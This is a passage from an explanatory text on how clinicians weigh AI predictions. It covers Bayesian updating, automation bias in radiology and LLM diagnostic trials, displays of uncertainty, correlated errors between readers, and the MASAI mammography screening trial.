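The simulation also left out how real clinicians would interpret a missing prediction. In the invented department, a patient without an alert has a 1.2% risk of sepsis. If the software hid the 1,100 lower-risk alerts because they were uncertain, the group without an alert would gain 180 septic patients and its average risk would rise to 2.9%. A doctor who took a missing alert as reassurance would be wrong most often about those 1,100 patients, whose risk is still 16%. A message that the prediction is too uncertain to support advice would at least let her tell them apart from the rest.

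## How clinicians weigh a model's output against their own judgment

When a doctor receives an alert, the model has usually already used much of what she knows about the patient, but not all of it. How far she should adjust the model's estimate depends on which of her observations it didn't use.

### Combining a prediction with other evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a prediction:

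posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the model's prediction. The likelihood ratio is how common the doctor's evidence is among patients with sepsis divided by how common it is among patients without sepsis.

In the invented emergency department, patients with lower-risk alerts have a 16% risk of sepsis, or odds of 180:920. Suppose the doctor notices that one of these patients has mottled skin that isn't in the record, and that this sign is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it. The odds rise to 720:920, a 44% risk, well above the 25% threshold for the more burdensome treatment.

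If a doctor's evidence is a fast pulse that the model has already used, the patient's risk stays at 16%. If she multiplies the odds by four anyway, she counts the pulse twice and will give a treatment that the risk doesn't justify. Double counting can also lead to undertreatment. A reassuring sign that is a quarter as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it would lower a 16% risk to 4.7%, below the 10% threshold for antibiotics, but only if the model hadn't already used it.

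Most evidence is partly new to the model. Mottled skin, for example, is more common in patients with low blood pressure, which is already a model input. The correct likelihood ratio therefore compares how common the sign is in septic and non-septic patients who have the same model inputs. If mottled skin is only twice as common in sepsis among such patients, the risk rises from 16% to 28%. Doctors can't look this ratio up, and they can't guess it without knowing which inputs the model uses.

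A doctor who sees only the alert label has to start from the 30% average risk for all flagged patients. New evidence with a likelihood ratio of four then raises her estimate to 63%, instead of the 44% she would reach by starting from the patient's own predicted risk.

### How radiologists combine an AI's probabilities with their own

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) measured how closely 227 radiologists follow Bayes' rule, using the cases of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier whose only input is the chest X-ray.

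The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of them saw each patient once. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read X-rays from 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In these two smaller groups, the researchers could directly compare the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. They judged accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

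The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its output optimally with a radiologist's opinion would have raised the AUROC to 0.88. In practice, seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when it gave a middling probability. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, and got worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent. More information can't hurt someone who combines it correctly, so the radiologists must have made a systematic error.

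To identify it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = d = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for the overlap between the two readings. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In this model, they also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

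These errors do not cancel out. A radiologist might put the probability of a finding at 20% and then see an AI output that is eight times as common when the finding is present as when it is absent.

| The AI's evidence | Correct probability | Probability implied by the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely new to the radiologist | 67% | 34% |
| Already visible to the radiologist | 20% | 34% |

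The clinician adjusts her judgment too little when the AI's output adds useful information and too much when it doesn't. A general instruction to trust the AI more, or less, would improve the results in one row of the table and worsen those in the other.

Ignoring the overlap can lead a radiologist to adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. If a finding is present in 10% of patients and the AI puts this patient at 30%, the AI's output alone is evidence for the finding. But a radiologist who sees an obvious shadow on the image would expect the AI to give perhaps 80%, so a figure of 30% should make her less sure. Such cases made up 22.5% of the readings in which the researchers could compare the two opinions. In these cases, seeing the AI's output increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have reduced it by 0.085.

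*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. An informative output can make people's decisions worse if they misjudge how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) extends this to show how the AI's ability and the amount of overlap determine whether it helps a worker, harms her or should decide alone.

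Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these errors, most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. That advice depends on the errors persisting. The participants saw 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand but had little chance to learn from experience with it. The researchers find that far more cases should go to radiologists with AI assistance if the radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly. The result is also an average, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analysed 140 of the radiologists to see who benefits. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, while a later analysis found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

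### Responding to a bare recommendation

The radiologists saw probabilities, but many tools show only a recommendation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how people respond to one. In the experiment, 377 US residents gave the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced about 60,000 pairs of initial and revised beliefs.

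People who already leaned towards the AI's answer barely changed their estimates. On average, a verdict of "over 21" had no effect once someone's initial estimate for that answer was above about 62%. People who had been almost certain of the opposite changed their estimates the most. Bayes' rule predicts nearly the reverse, because a given piece of evidence changes a probability most in the middle of the scale and least near the ends. The pattern was the same when participants received information about how accurate the AI was.

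The lay people guessing ages seem to have treated the model's verdict as a claim to reconcile with their own opinion rather than as evidence of a certain strength. If doctors do the same, a sepsis alert will move them too little when they already suspect sepsis and a long way when they have good reason to rule it out. But doctors have training and much more at stake, so they may respond differently.

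### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers measure how often clinicians follow bad advice by planting errors in it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

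*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, which they read both with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery), and the study recorded how often readers still called those scans unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong advice | Scans called unremarkable: no AI | Scans called unremarkable: false AI finding |
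|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The mammography results look worse partly because the study compared readings made with wrong advice to readings made with right advice. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers therefore includes both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. The aneurysm study has a better baseline because it compares the same readers with and without the AI, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings. Both studies suggest that experience protects readers from wrong advice, but neither establishes how much harm to expect in practice, where users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

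Clinicians also defer to advice they believe comes from people. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, two of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed that it came from an AI. This belief made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI but followed it just as much, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys of trust.

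Each doctor had two cases with wrong advice, and their results varied widely. Among radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. With so few cases each, some of this spread is luck, but an average would still be a poor guide to how any one doctor will behave.

### Trials with language models

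A language model's advice comes as fluent text, which might make its errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

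NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice.

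This trial shows that the quality of the advice matters a great deal, even to trained physicians who are free to ignore it. Like the mammography study, it had no group without advice, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Evidence from routine care is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who worked with PreA from those of colleagues who worked without it, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. Wholesale copying of PreA's assessments is therefore unlikely, because it should have made the notes systematically different. The comparison would not detect a few harmful cases of deference, or any benefit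 from good suggestions.

### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped them. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists each classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point with the advice.

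The gain was so small because dermatologists rarely corrected their mistakes when the AI was right, and switches to wrong answers offset more than half of those corrections. In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 (10%). In another 569, the dermatologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer in 82 (14%). The net gain was 57 correct decisions out of about 5,350.

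The dermatologists were no more willing to change a wrong answer than a right one. They benefited from the AI only because it was right in most cases where they disagreed with it. Dermatologists with more experience relied on it less, so experience, which protects clinicians from bad advice, may also keep them from using good advice.

Early trials of language models had a similar problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*), so the physicians with access missed most of what it could have added to their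 answers.

Newer studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more if they have had AI training or if the model is part of a collaborative workflow. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had AI training and scored well with error-free advice, but the training evidently did not teach them to spot errors.

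Doctors may also use a model mainly to confirm what they already think. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany. Nine described using AI to check a view they had already formed, and three said its answers had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Seeking a second opinion is sensible, but a chatbot has only the patient information the doctor types in. If she enters only the findings that made her suspect pneumonia, its agreement adds little to her own reasoning, and she risks counting the same evidence twice.

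### Explanations and confidence

Showing clinicians the reasons for a recommendation might keep them from accepting it blindly, because they can check those reasons. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that shows its reasons. It underlines behaviours in a child's records that match the official criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis based on how many it finds. Each of 21 clinicians judged two cases with the tool and two without.

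Accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain in a sample of 84 decisions. Confidence was higher with the tool, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), and it was high whether the tool's suggestion was right or wrong.

When the tool was wrong, trainees in the study were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. Judging from the percentages, this difference rests on only ten decisions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Its direction fits the mammography and aneurysm results, but ten decisions are too few to estimate its size reliably.

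Other findings on explanations conflict. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) cites a study in which a biased model made physicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations of its reasoning did not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. But *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) found that explanations helped in an experiment that included radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 X-rays.

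One plausible reason for the disagreement is that some explanations are easier for clinicians to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can recheck one spot on an image in seconds. The autism tool's underlined sentences are real observations from the child's record, so checking them one by one would not reveal that the overall conclusion was wrong.

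Misplaced confidence matters because a doctor who feels sure has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague. But it is not inevitable. Physicians in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues often followed wrong advice, but they were less confident in their diagnoses when they did. They had noticed a problem but lacked a reason to act on it. A warning that the advice was uncertain might have given them one.

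### Does showing uncertainty help?

The best evidence that showing physicians how reliable a model is can improve their diagnostic reasoning comes from a randomized trial of 72 physicians with AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave every physician ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with serious errors inserted into the recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

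Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the same flawed advice, so the gain is due to the cues. But the ratings were averages of ratings by three language models from different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so they amounted to new evidence about each recommendation. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, and other models may spot an inserted error more easily than a mistake they would have made too. The trial therefore supports displaying a good independent check, but is weaker evidence for displaying a model's own confidence. It also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

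Choi, Lim and colleagues (2023) did display a model's own uncertainty in *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model*. Their model estimates the risk of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and gives a 95% interval around each estimate. Twenty emergency physicians in South Korea each reviewed 100 past patients and estimated the risk before and after seeing the model's output. The researchers classed the model as uncertain if its interval included 5%, the threshold for action. The table gives the AUROC.

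| Patients | Model alone | Physicians before | Physicians after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.770 | 0.639 | 0.703 |
| Model fairly certain | 0.794 | 0.649 | 0.710 |
| Model uncertain | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Physician confident | 0.772 | 0.720 | 0.762 |
| Physician unsure | 0.770 | 0.610 | 0.694 |

The physicians improved most when they were unsure and when the model was fairly certain, which is how people should respond to uncertainty. When the model was uncertain, their performance did not change significantly, whereas the radiologists who saw intermediate probabilities from CheXpert got worse.

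Nobody knows whether the intervals caused this, because every physician saw them and none was shown the estimate alone. The smaller gain in uncertain cases also has a simpler possible explanation. The model performed poorly in those cases, with an AUROC of only 0.616, so even physicians who ignored the intervals would have gained less. In a survey afterwards, the physicians agreed that the intervals made the model more trustworthy (4.1 out of 5 on average). That result is ambiguous for a safety feature, because intervals are meant to lower trust in some of the predictions.

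Some tools display a set of possible answers, like a conformal prediction set but without a guarantee. AI Monshin, used by more than 1,400 medical facilities in Japan, takes a patient's history on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. For 381 patients who were later admitted to hospital, the list contained the right diagnosis only 45% of the time. Sakamoto and colleagues tested whether doctors would use the lists better if they first had to consider how reliable each one was. Twenty doctors diagnosed 20 cases, half of which had a list containing the right diagnosis. Ten of the doctors also had to say for each case whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

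The question did not help. Those doctors diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% in the control group. The study was small, and its confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13. This rules out the 15-point improvement its designers had hoped for, but not a modest one.

The doctors' answers to the question are more informative than the null result. When the right diagnosis was on the list, they said so 87% of the time, but when it was missing, they noticed only 36% of the time. The question asked them to adjust their trust, but they had no indication of which lists were doubtful. Afterwards, they estimated the system's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the control group. That difference was not statistically significant either, but it does not support the idea that reflection alone makes doctors more sceptical.

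These experiments differ too much to rank scores, intervals and sets against each other. The important difference seems to be whether the display gave clinicians new information about the case. The traffic light did, and the intervals did to a lesser extent, but just asking doctors to think about reliability did not.

### Adding clinicians to the invented example

Suppose clinicians in the hypothetical emergency department review all 1,350 alerts, accepting 360 of the 400 correct ones and 285 of the 950 false ones.

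| Invented example | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert accepted | 360 | 285 | 56% |
| Alert dismissed | 40 | 665 | 6% |

The clinicians' judgment adds information. They accept 90% of the correct alerts and 30% of the false ones, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of three and raises the probability of sepsis from 30% to 56%. The patients whose alerts they dismiss have an average risk of 6%, which is below the 10% treatment threshold. Compared with treating everyone who has an alert, the clinicians avoid 665 needless treatments and miss 40 cases of sepsis. This is an improvement if missing a case is less than about 17 times as harmful as treating someone needlessly, and the 10% threshold implies that it is nine times as harmful.

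The model also failed to flag 100 patients with sepsis. The clinicians would have found 70 of these patients without the software but found only 50 with it, because some clinicians took the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient was well. This is automation bias too, and it is harder to notice than a wrongly accepted alert because there is no record of a decision to examine.

The pipeline detects 360 + 50 = 410 of the 500 cases, or 82%. The model alone flags 80%, so a hospital that compared only these two figures would conclude that its clinicians add a little to the model and would miss that they had become less vigilant. Without that loss of vigilance, the pipeline would detect 430 cases, or 86%.

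Neither figure shows how many of the 400 flagged patients the clinicians would have found unaided, so neither shows whether the software has increased detection. If they would have found 340, they would have detected 410 cases without the software, the same number as with it. A hospital can learn how many they would have found only by measuring how its clinicians perform without the alerts, preferably before it switches the alerts on.

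## When a second check catches an error and when it repeats it

The model and the clinicians in the invented emergency department together miss 90 of the 500 patients with sepsis. Many hospitals would add another check, such as a second doctor, a pharmacist or a different piece of software. The number of those 90 patients that check finds depends on its performance on them, which can be much worse than its average performance.

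### Why two readers miss more than the product of their error rates

Suppose two radiologists read the same scans without seeing each other's answers, and each misses 20% of cancers. If their errors were independent, 20% × 20% = 4% of cancers would be missed by both. But some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose each radiologist misses 5% of the easier half and 35% of the harder half.

For an easy cancer, the chance that both miss it is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. For a hard one, it is 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, or 12.25%. The average is 6.25%, more than one and a half times 4%.

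The general formula uses each reader's miss rate for a particular case, m₁ and m₂. If the readers don't influence each other, the chance that both miss that case is m₁ × m₂, and averaging this over all cases gives

P(both miss) = average m₁ × average m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance measures whether the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. Here both are 15 points below average on easy cancers and 15 points above average on hard ones, so the covariance is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625.

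The second radiologist does worse than expected because seven in eight of the cancers the first one missed are hard to detect. She misses 31% of the cancers the first one missed, rather than the 20% she would miss in a random sample. Dependent errors are errors that fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

A second check with the opposite weaknesses would make the joint miss rate lower than if the two checks were independent. If it missed 35% of the easy cancers and 5% of the hard ones, the joint miss rate would be only 1.75%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, studied the same problem in safety systems for nuclear reactors. They point out that multiplying the two overall miss rates gives the correct joint rate if just one of the checks fails equally often on every kind of case,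 however much the other varies.

They also show how to find the worst case when only the second check's average miss rate is known, by assigning its failures to the cases the first check handles worst. A second check that misses 20% on average might miss 40% of the hard cancers and none of the easy ones. The joint rate would be 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 7%. This ceiling holds only if the cancers within each group are about equally hard. If the second check were an exact copy of the first, the joint rate would be 20%.

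Real screening programmes miss more cancers than any of these calculations predict. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening detected about 70–72% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two radiologists read every mammogram. If the radiologists' errors were independent, each would have to miss more than half of all cancers to produce this result. More likely, some tumours were invisible to both radiologists or had not yet formed.

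### When the second reader sees the first answer

The formula assumes that the readers don't influence each other. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the two German radiologists as independent, but in some programmes the second reader sees the first one's assessment.

Suppose the second radiologist sees "no cancer" and gives up a quarter of the correct suspicions she would otherwise have had. When the first radiologist has missed a cancer, she now misses it too in 28.75% of easy cases and 51.25% of hard ones. The joint miss rate is

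(0.05 × 0.2875 + 0.35 × 0.5125) / 2 = 0.097

It has risen from 6.25% to 9.7%. The second radiologist catches about half of the first radiologist's misses, compared with 69% when she reads alone. Seeing the first answer can also help, because she can look more closely at areas her colleague marked, but this doesn't help with areas the colleague overlooked.

### A radiologist and a detection tool as one system

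Software can influence a reader in the same way. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models a radiologist and a computer-aided detection tool as a single system. The tool marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Ideally, the radiologist examines the image unaided, then looks at anything the tool has marked. A tumour would then go unnoticed only if both overlooked it, though the radiologist could still misjudge one she had noticed.

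The team doubted that people would keep these steps apart, so their main model allows the tool to affect the reader in any way. For each kind of cancer, the model uses the reader's miss rate when the tool is right, her miss rate when the tool is wrong, and how often the tool is wrong. The table shows their example, which uses made-up but realistic rates.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
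| Share of all cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the tool is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the tool is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

The reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the tool's miss rate on easy cancers to a tenth of its current level would lower this only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%, even though they are nine times rarer, because the tool's errors on those cancers affect the reader most. Even with a perfect tool, the reader would miss 16.6%, because the reader sometimes dismisses a correct mark.

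The group then analysed a British trial of a real tool, the R2 ImageChecker. Fifty readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the tool and once without. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that unaided readers missed 24.7% of the cancers and the tool failed to mark a quarter of them. If these errors had been independent, an unaided reader and the tool would have missed the same cancer 6.2% of the time, but they did so 14.3% of the time. Unaided readers missed 57% of the cancers that the tool missed and 14% of those it marked.

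Even this tool could have cut readers' miss rate from 24.7% to 14.3% if they had acted on every correct mark and otherwise decided as before. Their miss rate with the tool was 24.2%. Among the cancers the tool marked, 147 decisions improved with the tool and 113 got worse. Among those it missed, 73 improved and 89 got worse. Some of these changes are noise, because people change their minds between two readings anyway. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the test treated every reading as independent, although the second group comes from only 15 cancers.

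The same group's follow-up, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), used a set of cases in which the tool had missed 20 of 30 cancers. After the researchers dropped six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram, readers with the tool found 61% of the rest, and different readers without it found 73%. When the tool had put no marks on the images, readers with it missed 67% of the cancers, compared with 46% for readers without it.

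The two groups of readers may have differed in skill, since the researchers did not assign them at random and those with the tool also missed more of the correctly marked cancers (19% against 10%, not a significant difference). Still, direct observation supports the explanation that readers took an unmarked image as a sign that there was no cancer. This habit is reasonable with a tool that marks most images, but it is harmful when the tool has missed a tumour. In the main trial it helped with healthy women, as unnecessary recalls for further tests fell from 15.5% to 9.7% when the tool left a normal mammogram unmarked.

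Some readers apparently did worse with the tool. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) sorted the main trial's readers by their skill without the tool, and its cancers by how many readers missed them without it. The 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher with the tool. The six most skilled readers' rate for the 15 hardest cancers was 14.5 points lower (95% confidence interval 3 to 26). The tool had marked only four of those 15 cancers.

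This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The team set the group boundaries after seeing where the effects lay, and the loss among the best readers is only about 13 readings. Readers chosen for their good unaided results would also tend to do a little worse on any other test, though the team argues that this had little effect here.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning such tools to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that people miss, even if average accuracy does not improve. A developer who optimises only average accuracy can easily build a tool that finds what radiologists would have found anyway.

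### MASAI: an AI score that sets the number of readers

Newer software can mark images and also determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this use by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes a trial in which a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In both arms of the trial, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. Radiologists in the AI group saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they also saw marks on suspicious areas, after first looking at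 the mammogram without the marks. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and a radiologist always made the final decision.

The first analysis covered about 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group. The table shows where the cancers were in that half.

| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
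|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7% of women with the top score had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Another 306 women had no score because the software failed to process their images, so they received standard reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for the whole trial. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

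| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| First 80,000 women: cancers found per 1,000 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| First 80,000 women: recalls without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| First 80,000 women: readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| All women: interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All women: sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| All women: specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and the interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the researchers present these counts as descriptive only.

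The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of the extra ones would never have caused harm. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers across the full trial. Combined with the rates in the table, this implies roughly 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

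The next screening would probably have found some of the others, and finding them earlier may help those women. Others might never have become dangerous. In the first analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never do. Later screening rounds should help show how much of the gain is real.

### Letting the model decide how much checking a case gets

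MASAI is strong evidence that a model can direct human checking well. When every mammogram gets a second reader, that reader finds few additional cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.44 per 1,000 women, or about one per 2,300 second readings. Cancers were about 74 times as common among mammograms with the model's top score as among those with lower scores, so second readers of the top-scoring mammograms had far more cancers to find.

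However, the trial measured only the combined effect of its changes. Removing the second reader for 92% of women may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the scores and marks helped radiologists find others. A hospital that cut readers without giving the remaining ones the scores and marks could not expect the same result.

The design also makes the radiologist's errors more dependent on the software's. If the software gives a low score to a woman who has cancer, only one radiologist reads her mammogram, and that radiologist knows the score. The trial team deliberately let the radiologist see it, expecting that a low score would discourage false alarms, but it can also discourage correct suspicions.

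In data from the Norwegian screening programme, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under MASAI's rules, the other 55% of interval cancers would have had a single reader. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5%, while the second was almost unchanged at 44.5%. The upgrade therefore improved the software only on cancers that radiologists were already finding, and a hospital that judged it by average accuracy would overestimate its value as a second check.

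Some interval cancers show no visible signs on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37.

MASAI's radiologists all worked at one centre, most had long experience, and they used one make of scanner and one version of the software. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may rely too much on the software once they believe it is safe. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a much larger test has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

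### Checks that use different evidence

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. Any image with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. Reading by two radiologists plus AI was superior to conventional reading. This design prevents the AI result from influencing the radiologists' initial readings, as it can in MASAI, but it doesn't reduce the number of first or second readings.

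Keeping opinions separate doesn't help if dense breast tissue hides a tumour from every person and program that looks at the mammogram. A check then has to use other evidence to find the tumour. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of such a check. Researchers invited women whose mammograms radiologists had judged normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan or no MRI scan.

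Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that women who had a supplemental MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". The AI examined the same mammograms as the radiologists, but it was used to choose who needed a different test, and the MRI supplied the new evidence. This approach does not help women whose cancers the AI also scored as low risk.

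### Pharmacists, panels and predicted disagreement

The same reasoning applies to a pharmacist who checks a prescription. In the carboplatin example, the doctor prescribes 425 mg because the patient's kidney filtration rate, estimated from a blood test, is 60. If the true rate is 36, the dose should be 305 mg. A pharmacist who repeats the calculation will catch an arithmetic mistake, but she will get 425 mg again because she starts from the same wrong estimate. To catch this error, she needs other evidence, such as an earlier result or a direct measurement. If the doctor and pharmacist both rely on the same software to warn of drug interactions, both can miss an interaction that isn't in its database.

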